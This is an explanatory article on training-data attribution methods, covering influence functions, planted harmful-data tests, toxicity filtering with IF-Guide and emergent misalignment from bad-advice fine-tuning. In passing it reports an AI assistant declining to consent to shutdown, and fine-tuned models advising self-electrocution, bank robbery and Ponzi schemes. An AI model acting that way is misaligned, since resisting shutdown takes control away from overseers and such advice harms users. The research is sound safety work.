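# Using data-attribution methods to identify harmful or beneficial training examples

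## What an attribution score measures

Training data attribution methods estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. The behaviour may be a single answer from a chatbot, a fact the model can recall, or a tendency such as complying with dangerous requests. A method takes a query, which is a prompt, an answer or a set of answers that represents the behaviour, and gives each training example a number called its attribution score. Developers use the scores to decide which data to remove, relabel, rewrite or collect more of.

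*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the term "attribution" overloaded. In machine learning, it can also mean finding documents that support a statement, whether or not any model was trained on them. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses data attribution alongside a different technique, which attributes an output to a model's internal features or components.

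### How a model learns from examples

A language model is a large function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, the loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually comes next, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The training program changes each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its slope, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

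A training example affects the finished model only through the parameter updates its gradient produced, and these mix with the updates from all the other examples. The final parameters contain no record of which example changed them, so attribution methods have to estimate each example's contribution.

Developers usually train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the models learned to predict raw text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained them on example prompts with example answers. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The DPO loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer towards the preferred one, relative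 to the model at the start of that stage. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the models' own successful answers. A "training example" may therefore be a passage of web text, a prompt with its answer, or a pair of answers, depending on the stage.

Many experiments fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. With fewer trainable parameters, the gradients used for attribution have fewer entries, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) lists several scoring methods that rely on LoRA to reduce the computing resources they need.

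### Leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures how the model would differ if one training example had been missing, by deleting the example, training again in the same way, and comparing the behaviour of the two models.

Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every training example. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at two dollars per processor-hour. Repeating that for a million documents would cost $2.75 trillion. Retraining once per example is impractical even for a short stage of training. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on preference training, uses about 209,000 preference pairs and reports roughly 40 GPU-hours for one full training run on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. One retraining per pair would take about 8.4 million GPU-hours, or close to a year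 on a thousand processors. The same paper computes gradient-based scores for all the pairs, though for a different purpose, in about 63 GPU-hours.

Some methods retrain on a limited number of random subsets of the training data, then fit a second, simpler model that predicts behaviour from the choice of subset. They need fewer runs than leave-one-out, but still many. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the older retraining methods as requiring too much compute even for small models. Another problem is that two training runs on identical data generally give different models, which is the central concern of *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025).

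### The influence function

An influence function replaces retraining with a calculation on the trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to check whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

Suppose that training on n examples has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss. If an example z is given a small extra weight ε, training instead minimises the average loss plus ε·L(z), where L(z) is the loss on z. The minimum shifts from θ to θ + Δ, and the task is to find Δ.

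At a lowest point all slopes are zero. At the old one, the gradient of the average loss was zero. At the new one, that gradient and the gradient of the added term must cancel. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss at the new point is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each parameter moves. Hence

HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z).

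Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss, and the example pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and therefore how strongly the rest of the data limits how far the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a distance, which for the same push is much larger where the average loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.

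What remains is to carry the shift over to the query q. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes by its own gradient times the shift, ∇L(q)ᵀΔ. Removing z amounts to giving it the extra weight ε = −1/n, since it had weight 1/n before. Putting these together gives the score:

score(z, q) = (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The score is the predicted rise in the query's loss if training example z is removed. A positive score means that training on the example strengthens the behaviour in the query, and a negative score means that it weakens it. (*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that Koh and Liang's quantity has the opposite sign because it tracks the effect of adding weight to an example rather than removing it.) Whether a positive score is desirable depends on the query. If the query is an answer that explains how to build a weapon, the developer wants to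 find the examples with high positive scores and remove them. If it is a correct proof, the developer wants to find more examples like the high-scoring ones.

The derivation assumes that training has converged to a unique minimum and that the change in the example's weight is small enough for a linear approximation to hold. Neural networks violate the first assumption because developers stop training early and many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature so that its inverse exists.

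Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping changes what an influence score measures. They split the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts and found that calculation errors made up little of it. Most of the gap arose because the two methods measure different things. On a neural network, the formula estimates how the finished model would shift if one example's weight changed while the model stayed close to its current parameters and predictions. Retraining from scratch doesn't limit where the parameters end up. The scores tracked retraining well for logistic regression, a simple one-layer classifier, but poorly for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues have since derived the same formula without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point, by differentiating through the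 training run and letting it grow long. This derivation justifies the formula's use in deep learning better than the original did, but the formula still gives only a local estimate.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose we fit a model with one parameter, θ, by least squares to the training examples 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², and the mean minimizes the average loss, so θ = 4. Let the query be the number 2, which has loss ½(4 − 2)² = 2.

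The query's gradient is 4 − 2 = 2, and the gradient of an example x is 4 − x. The Hessian is 1 because the slope of the average loss increases by 1 for each unit increase in θ. The score is therefore ¼ × 2 × (4 − x).

| Example removed | Its gradient | Predicted change in query loss | Estimate after real removal | Real change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1.5 | 5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 | 4.67 | +1.56 |
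| 3 | 1 | +0.5 | 4.33 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −6 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

The scores have the right signs and rank the four examples correctly, but their sizes are wrong. The prediction for 10 is impossible, because the query's loss is only 2 and cannot fall by 3. There are two sources of error. First, dropping one of four examples is not a small change of weight, so removing 10 moves the estimate by 2, not the 1.5 given by the formula. Second, the formula extends the query's current slope in a straight line, but the loss flattens out as the estimate nears 2. For the example 1, both errors make the prediction too low.

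The example 1 helps more than the example 2, both by the formula and in reality, even though 2 matches the query exactly and a search for data resembling the query would pick it. The estimate is too high, and 1 pulls it down more because 1 is further below it.

A score is also specific to one model trained on one dataset. Deleting the 10 first makes the estimate exactly 2. The gradient of the query's loss is then zero, so every remaining example scores zero, even though removing the 1 or the 3 would still raise that loss by 0.125.

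### Harmful examples and harmful-looking ones

A harmful example is one whose presence in training makes an unwanted behaviour more likely. A harmful-looking example is one whose text a reader or a classifier would call harmful. The second description concerns the text alone. The first concerns the effect on a model, and no amount of reading settles it. (A beneficial example, correspondingly, is one whose presence makes a wanted behaviour more likely.)

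Koh and Liang give two examples of accurate training data making a model's predictions worse. In the first, they trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found correctly labelled training images of a 7 that made the model less sure that a particular test image was a 7, because the shapes were so different. In the second, they trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the training data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The three readmitted children pushed the model towards the error and the fourth pushed against it. All four records were accurate, so a developer who deleted the three would discard true information,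 when the fault lay in the 20 missing records.

Attribution scores can also help decide which examples to check first. In one experiment, researchers flipped the labels on a random tenth of a set of spam and non-spam emails, then simulated a person who inspects emails one at a time and corrects the wrong labels. Inspecting the most influential emails first repaired the dataset sooner than starting with those with the highest loss or choosing emails at random. The scores were used only to order the emails, since the simulated person determined the correct labels.

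### Scaling to large language models

These models were tiny by present standards. The convolutional network that Koh and Liang used to compare predictions with retraining had 2,616 parameters. The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with billions of parameters it is too large to store, let alone invert.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoided this problem with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and computed scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC first treats the layers of the network as independent, which splits the huge table into one block per layer. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million parameters, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that block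 using two small tables, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Each table has a million entries and takes little compute to invert. The last step, the eigenvalue correction, re-measures the curvature along the directions given by the two small tables. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the rest of the network as fixed.

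They still had to compute a gradient for each candidate training sequence, which would take as much compute as pretraining if done for a whole corpus. They tried shortlisting 10,000 sequences per query by word overlap, but this left out the most interesting cases, which were related to the query in theme but not in wording. So they also scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, and reused each gradient for dozens of queries.

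One query was a reply in which an early AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two, neither of which looks harmful, were a scene with the computer HAL in a later novel of the *2001* series and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The scores came from pretrained models and pretraining data, while the assistant that gave the reply was a larger model that had also been fine-tuned. The scores are therefore evidence about how such a reply became possible, but much weaker evidence about why the assistant chose it.

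No single sequence dominated the influence on any of the plotted queries. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top one per cent of sequences carried between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary for general readers, still describes the influence as diffuse, because each sequence contributes much less than the information in a typical sentence. This suggests that deleting a handful of documents is unlikely to remove a behaviour.

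The most surprising finding was that scores depended on the order of phrases. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top sequences always mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested this pattern with an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training sequences that gave the office before the name scored high under many different rewordings. When the name came first, the score dropped sharply, and it stayed at that lower level when everything except the name was removed. The reversed sentence apparently taught the model the string "Zorald Pfaff" but nothing about who he was.

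At first, this finding was only about scores. Influence functions are local, and real training might have connected the two orders in a way the formula misses. Other researchers later confirmed the finding, as Roger Grosse recounts in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented relations stated in one order and tested it on the other. It did no better than chance, a failure now known as the reversal curse.

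### Other families of score

EK-FAC is among the more faithful methods but also among the slower ones, and several other methods score examples with less compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts current methods into five groups, most of which use gradients.

Gradient similarity compares the gradient of the training example with that of the query and leaves out the curvature. TracIn is a well-known method of this kind (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). In the four-number example, leaving out the curvature changes nothing because the Hessian is 1, but with more parameters it can change the scores a lot. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian in their classifier of 1s and 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help and every other image appeared to hurt, so the scores no longer showed which sevens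 were misleading. Grosse and colleagues found that the top sequences by gradient similarity had no noticeable relationship to the query. Intermediate methods compress each training gradient, store it once and apply a rough curvature estimate. *LoRIF* (2026) takes this approach to a 70-billion-parameter model, and reports that on a small GPT-2 model EK-FAC was more accurate but orders of magnitude slower.

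A probe needs no gradients. It is a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. A researcher might record activations on rude and on polite replies, take the difference of the two averages, and score each training example by how far its activations lie along that direction. (Some influence methods are hybrids that use such a direction in place of the query answer.) A probe shows how the model represents an example, which is a weaker finding than showing that training on the example had an effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training data that a model represents most like its output, and explicitly makes no claim of influence.

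An LLM judge is a language model that reads an example and rates it against written criteria, such as whether the answer complies with a dangerous request. It uses only the text, so its rating doesn't depend on which model was trained on the example.

Word matching is the simplest method. The standard formula, BM25, comes from search engines and scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. It takes little compute, yet it is often hard to beat at finding the documents that state a fact. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many attribution methods on three kinds of task and found that none was best on all of them.

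### From a high score to a changed model

Three claims about a training example are easy to confuse: that it looks related to the behaviour, that an attribution score ranks it high, and that changing it changes the model. Reading the example supports the first claim, and computing the score supports the second, but only training a model with the example changed supports the third.

The training examples that state a fact are not always the ones that influence the model's output. The sentence "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" states the fact in the query, yet it scored low, and the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3 suggest the low score was correct. Yu and colleagues created the opposite case by planting documents that copied the format of their queries but contained none of the answers. Several methods could then no longer identify the documents that had taught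 the facts.

A retraining test checks the third claim. The researcher changes the flagged data, trains again, and measures whether the behaviour changes as the scores predicted. Because single examples in a large dataset have small effects, the researcher usually removes many at once. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes such a test, a full retraining without the top-scored examples. It also includes a check that needs less compute, which trains the finished model a little further on those examples and measures whether the probability of the query rises.

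The retraining test needs a comparison, because removing any data may change a model, and so may random variation between training runs. The random-removal baseline is the result of removing an equal number of examples at random, retraining and measuring the same behaviour. In the four-number example, removing one number at random raises the query's loss by about 0.69 on average, while removing the 10, which has the lowest score, lowers it by 2. If the random removals had also lowered it by 2, the test would have given no reason to prefer using the score to choosing at random.

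## Harmful and toxic text mixed into a training set

The easiest test of an attribution method is to mix known harmful examples into clean data and see whether the method ranks them first. Researchers fine-tune a model on the mixture, take one of its harmful answers as the query, and score every training example. Because they already know which examples are harmful, they can check the ranking without retraining the model.

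Studies that plant harmful text in a training set usually report two measures of how well an attribution method finds it. Precision in the top k is the share of the k highest-scoring examples that belong to the planted group. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the whole ranking. It is 1 when every planted example outranks every clean one, and roughly the planted group's share of the data when the order is random.

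### Scores from activations instead of parameters

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* mixes 250 harmful examples, each a dangerous request with a compliant answer, into 4,750 ordinary instructions. A Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 0.5 per cent of 1,000 held-out dangerous requests after fine-tuning on clean data alone, and to all 1,000 after fine-tuning on the mixture. The rate rose from 1.3 to 99.2 per cent for a Qwen model and from 11.4 to 100 per cent for a Llama 3 model, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the behaviour.

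The paper's own method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), computes a signature for the query and for every training example. Each signature is a list of numbers in two halves, both taken from one layer of the model. The first half is the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. The second half is a gradient with respect to activations instead of parameters. It measures how the loss on the answer would change if the activations at the answer's first token changed. Each training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and the query's, which depends only on the angle between them. RepT uses the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before, or the last layer if no single one stands out.

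The results for Llama 2 are below. The planted examples make up 5 per cent of the data, so a random ranking would have a precision of 0.05 at any depth.

| Method | How it scores | Precision, top 10 | Precision, top 250 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | gradients and curvature | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| DataInf | cheaper influence function for LoRA | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| LoGra | compressed gradients and curvature | 0.206 | 0.110 | 0.191 |
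| RapidIn | compressed gradients | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| TracIn | gradient similarity | 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.117 |
| TracIn, normalised | the same, with gradients rescaled | 0.635 | 0.188 | 0.332 |
| LESS | cosine similarity of gradients | 0.904 | 0.240 | 0.591 |
| RepT | activations and their gradients | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

RepT ranked about 247 of the 250 planted examples in its top 250, while LESS, the next-best method, ranked 60 there. Results were similar for the other two models, where RepT's precision in the top 250 was 0.966 and 0.992.

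Several methods did worse than chance in the top 10, which suggests that something pushed the planted examples down the list. The paper's explanation is answer length. An example's gradient is the average of the gradients for each token in its answer. These point in different directions and partly cancel out, so longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. If the token gradients were equal in size and unrelated in direction, the average for a 100-token answer would be a fifth as large as for a 4-token answer. Methods that multiply gradients without rescaling them therefore give short answers the most extreme scores, whatever their content, and a long harmful answer can rank below a short harmless one. Rescaling the gradients raised TracIn's precision in the top 10 from 0.035 to 0.635.

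A second experiment in the paper supports this explanation. The researchers planted 100 factual errors among 900 clean examples, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag. Each wrong answer was about a sentence long. The plain influence function did well, with a precision of 0.76 in the top 10 for Llama 2, and rescaling made TracIn worse on all three models. The length bias that hid the long harmful answers probably helped the methods find these short wrong ones, so a gradient method's good results on short answers may be partly due to their length.

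In a third experiment, the planted examples began with the meaningless prefix "TY" and had an insult inserted into an otherwise ordinary answer. The gradient methods performed close to chance, with LESS a partial exception, while RepT again found nearly all of the planted examples. RepT was also faster, taking 26 minutes when all the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model were fine-tuned, compared with 140 hours for LESS.

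These figures show that RepT separates two very different kinds of text. The harmful queries come from the same collection as the planted examples, while the clean data consists of everyday instructions. A method can do well by recognising dangerous requests followed by answers that comply, and the end of the prompt and the start of the answer are good places to look for that. Half of RepT's signature consists of hidden states (activations), and Jiao and colleagues class plain similarity of hidden states as a baseline, not as attribution. The RepT paper also doesn't report retraining the model without the top-ranked examples. The test counts every planted example as an equally correct find, so it cannot show whether the first on the list did more harm than the two-hundredth.

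### Safe words in an unsafe query

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case. They started with 41,573 ordinary conversations and added either 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with chatbots, or 65 from XSTest-Response. Unsafe examples made up about 0.2 per cent of the data, compared with 5 per cent in the RepT experiment. They also added more than 120 examples of dangerous requests with safe answers, because developers use such data to teach models to refuse.

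One group of researchers scored training examples by the cosine similarity between their compressed gradients and that of a query. The method performed badly when the query was a Llama 3 model's own unsafe answers, with an AUPRC of 0.047 on ToxicChat and 0.354 on XSTest-Response. The researchers traced the problem to the neutral words that any fluent answer contains. To test this, they used the gradient of one token at a time as the query. On XSTest-Response, "and" gave an AUPRC of 0.04 and "the" gave 0.07, while "poison" gave 0.18 and "commit" gave 0.27. The useful signal came from the unsafe words, but neutral words outnumbered them in long answers.

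A small calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a gradient has only two parts, one from neutral words and one from unsafe words. Let the query be (90, 30), an unsafe training example (60, 60) and a harmless one (100, 0). The harmless example ranks first because its cosine similarity with the query is 0.95, while the unsafe example's is 0.89. Removing the neutral part from the query leaves (0, 30), which changes the harmless example's score to 0 and the unsafe example's to 0.71. Removing the neutral part from the unsafe example as well raises its score to 1.

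Pan and colleagues' remedy, DABUF, changes the query. They ran a moderation classifier, a model trained to flag unsafe text in a fixed set of categories, over the whole training set. It flagged fewer than 200 examples. People read these and discarded the false alarms, and the rest became the query. For the Llama 3 model, the AUPRC rose to 0.52 on ToxicChat and 0.74 on XSTest-Response. The 100 highest-scoring examples included 51 of the 97 unsafe ones from ToxicChat, so deleting all 100 would remove 49 harmless examples and leave 46 unsafe ones.

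On ToxicChat, DABUF beat two leading moderation classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using a query of 20 confirmed examples. Across the jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to drop its safety training), its lead over the best existing detector was at most 7.5 per cent in AUPRC. DABUF also used one of those classifiers to find its query, so on these tests it supplements a classifier more than it replaces one.

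Pan and colleagues removed the 100 highest-scoring examples, retrained, and found that the new models complied with fewer unsafe requests. This is better evidence than a ranking alone, but they used only 30 test prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response. A single prompt changes the result by 3 to 5 percentage points, so the test can detect a large improvement but cannot reliably rank filters that perform about equally well.

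Attribution had a much clearer advantage on gender bias. Pan and colleagues took 10,000 short biographies labelled with the person's occupation and added 150 biographies of female physicians with the label changed to "nurse". A moderation classifier would not flag these examples, because each is a polite description of a doctor with the wrong job title. The model's answers are also only a word or two long, so neutral words interfere little and the answers themselves can serve as the query. The score beat its competitors by up to 44.1 per cent, but the competition was weaker because existing safety classifiers do not cover this kind of bias. The comparison was instead with a general measure of text similarity.

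A successor paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, separates the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from the neutral ones, such as stop words and harmless facts, that make it fluent. Its method reduces the noise from the neutral tokens in both the query and the training examples, as in the last step of the calculation above. The paper reports large gains over earlier attribution methods on jailbreaks and gender bias, and better results than the leading detectors, most of which are moderation classifiers.

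### Toxic text in ordinary web pages

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of toxicity in training text that had no deliberately planted toxic examples. They trained Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC influence functions to score each training example. They first tried the model's own toxic completions as queries, but these were too rare and too similar, so they instead averaged the gradients of many toxic completions from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set. Because they had no list of correct answers to check the scores against, they had to judge them by training models.

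Deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining from scratch achieved little. Removing up to 10 per cent of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of it reduced toxicity by 33 per cent but raised perplexity by 21 per cent. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) The highest-scoring documents were often full of punctuation and words like "the", the same kind of noise that Pan and colleagues found.

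Coalson and colleagues changed the score in two ways. They subtracted the influence on non-toxic completions from the influence on toxic ones, and they scored single tokens instead of whole documents. In the notation of the influence formula, and leaving out the constant 1/n, the score is

score(token) = (∇L(toxic) − ∇L(safe))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token),

where L(toxic) and L(safe) are the average losses on the two sets of completions. A comma makes both kinds of completion more likely by about the same amount, so its two influences nearly cancel, while an insult helps mainly the toxic kind. Scoring by token needs no new theory. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient is a sum too, and the document's score divides exactly into token scores. A short burst of abuse in a long, harmless article can then stand out.

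Selecting only the highest-scoring tokens did not work well. The final procedure, IF-Guide, marks the top 1 per cent of tokens and ranks documents by the number and scores of their marked tokens. Starting with the highest-ranked document, it selects the marked tokens and their immediate neighbours until it has 2 per cent of all tokens in the dataset, or about 20 million.

IF-Guide leaves the selected tokens in the data and reverses their effect on training. The loss on a document becomes

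loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens),

with λ set to 1. Training lowers the first term by making ordinary tokens more likely, as usual, and lowers the second by making the selected tokens less likely. After a deletion, a model can still learn the same toxic phrases from documents that the filter missed. The penalty trains the model against those phrases, and the rest of each document still contributes to learning.

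To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model generate 25 completions for each of up to 10,000 prompts, then counted the prompts for which Detoxify, an automatic classifier, labeled at least one completion toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity and by accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage. The table gives the results for a Pythia model with a billion parameters.

| Treatment | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
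|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Delete examples containing banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Delete examples that Detoxify rates toxic | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO after training | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Steer word choice with a second model (RAD) | 13.8% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most but also harmed fluency the most. Perplexity rose by 19 per cent for this model and by 29 per cent for a Llama model of similar size. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data and expect the harm to shrink at larger scale, but they lacked the resources to test this. The harm nearly disappeared when they applied the penalty to models that had already finished ordinary training. Toxic completions then became 3.9 to 8.3 times rarer, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5 per cent and accuracy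 fell by at most 1.4 per cent.

The size of the improvement also depends on which classifier measures toxicity. Detoxify both selected the toxic queries and scored the models, which favours IF-Guide as well as the filter that uses Detoxify. When measured with a different classifier, trained to detect implied insults and stereotypes, IF-Guide reduced the share of prompts with a toxic completion from 56.3 to 23.0 per cent, a 2.4-fold reduction instead of a 9-fold one. This was still the best result, but RAD was close behind at 27.8 per cent.

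It is harder to tell how much of the success is due to attribution. The filters in the table select text by its appearance and delete it, while IF-Guide selects text by influence and trains against it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the selection method from the effect of penalising. Penalising the text that Detoxify flags might have worked nearly as well. The researchers' case against deletion also rests on their first experiment, which used the uncorrected scores. The experiment does show that influence scores can pick out 2 per cent of tokens that are worth penalising, which is useful, but it does not show that those tokens made the original model toxic.

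Tokens selected with one model worked almost as well for training another, and the smallest model often selected them as well as the largest. Using a small model saves time, since scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours with the smallest model (after some other speedups) and 145 hours with the Llama model. The result also suggests that the scores reflect properties of the text that matter to many models, more than the history of any one model. Another experiment casts doubt on the claim that the treated models never learn toxic concepts. The researchers estimated a direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from non-toxic prompts, then subtracted it while the model was writing. When they subtracted enough of it, the IF-Guide model produced toxic completions for every prompt. The model seems to have learned what toxic text is and also to suppress it, as one would expect from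 training with a penalty.

### Attribution against moderation classifiers

A developer who only wants to remove unsafe text could run a moderation classifier instead of using attribution. DATE-LM, by Jiao and colleagues, includes that option. Its toxicity task hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and uses other unsafe examples from the same sources as queries. The researchers confirmed that adding the unsafe examples made models behave worse, then tested several forms of gradient similarity, as well as LESS, DataInf and EK-FAC, with similarity of hidden states as a simple baseline.

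Classifiers built on language models could match or beat the attribution methods. Yijun Pan and Jiaqi Ma worked on both this benchmark and DABUF, so the more favourable result for DABUF did not come from a rival research group. DABUF's lead over the classifiers on jailbreaks was small and could easily disappear with a different dataset or model.

The attribution methods did substantially worse when Jiao and colleagues added safe examples that resemble harmful ones to the clean data. These are mostly refusals, in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines. A refusal shares its prompt and much of its vocabulary with the harmful answer, so its activations and gradients can look similar, but training on it has the opposite effect. Deleting refusals by mistake could make a model more willing to comply with dangerous requests, whereas deleting a few harmless recipes would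 not affect its safety. The clean data in the RepT experiment was a general instruction set with no refusals deliberately added, which may partly explain why its scores were near-perfect and the scores here were weaker.

A classifier is the sensible first choice for harms it already covers, because it is simple to run and needs no access to the trained model. The case for attribution is stronger for data like the mislabelled physicians, where the fault lies in what the model learns from the example and no classifier has a category for it.

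### Harms that planted tests leave out

A planted test shows that a method can retrieve a known and distinctive group of examples. It is weaker evidence that the method can find harms nobody has noticed, because every score needs a query. In the experiments above, the researchers knew what they had planted and drew their queries from the same source or from the behaviour it was meant to cause. Pan and colleagues found that the variety of the query mattered. Their results on ToxicChat improved steadily as the query grew from 3 examples to 30, because the unsafe conversations varied widely. A harm unlike anything in the query could rank near the bottom of the list.

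The planted groups are also large compared with a handful of harmful documents. Even the smallest group in Pan and colleagues' experiments contained 65 examples with a common theme, and the model trained on each example four times. None of these tests measures whether a method could find two or three documents in a corpus of millions, where false alarms would also far outnumber real finds.

Harmful examples that look harmless can also make a test's scoring wrong. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, a paper on cleaning fine-tuning data, reports that seemingly benign datasets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety without any obvious sign. If a test plants known harmful examples in a dataset like this, a method that correctly ranks the hidden ones high is penalised for each of them, and a method that merely recognises offensive text would score higher.

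Attribution methods should be tested on behaviour that arose without anyone planting it, because the results can be very different from those on planted data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this with a model that became more compliant with harmful requests during ordinary DPO training. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers first mixed data known to cause broad misbehaviour into benign data. The methods worked there, with an LLM judge doing best, followed by a probe. But for most of the habits studied that the open model OLMo had picked up in its normal training, no method beat removing documents at random. One such habit was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Removing the 10 per cent of documents that the methods selected did not make the model say it any less, even though fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents contained both "valid"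 and either "feeling" or "concern".

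## Bad-advice examples that cause more or less misalignment

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines which pieces of bad advice cause the most emergent misalignment. In the planted tests, an attribution method had to pick harmful text out of a mostly harmless dataset. Here, every example in the main datasets is bad advice, so finding examples that look harmful doesn't help.

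### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these answers told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. The paper counts misalignment as emergent only if the question and the bad content of the answer are both outside the subject of the training data, and the change is not merely a loss of ability. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice does not qualify.

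Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on bad advice causes misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code does. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. After fine-tuning on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ten ways to make money fast. Fine-tuning on the correct answers did not cause misalignment, so the wrong answers caused it, not the questions or the extra training.

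Wang and colleagues think the fine-tuned model imitates a kind of character it had already learned. They think acting like someone who would give bad advice can help the model predict that advice, but also brings out the character's other habits. They split the model's activations into many recurring features and found one that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

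The explanation is still contested. Domingues and colleagues describe rival accounts that attribute the effect to the intention the data imply or to the training process itself, and note that nobody has tested these accounts against each other on the same models and data. Data that are merely odd can also shift a model's behaviour. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a judge then rated 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers misaligned.

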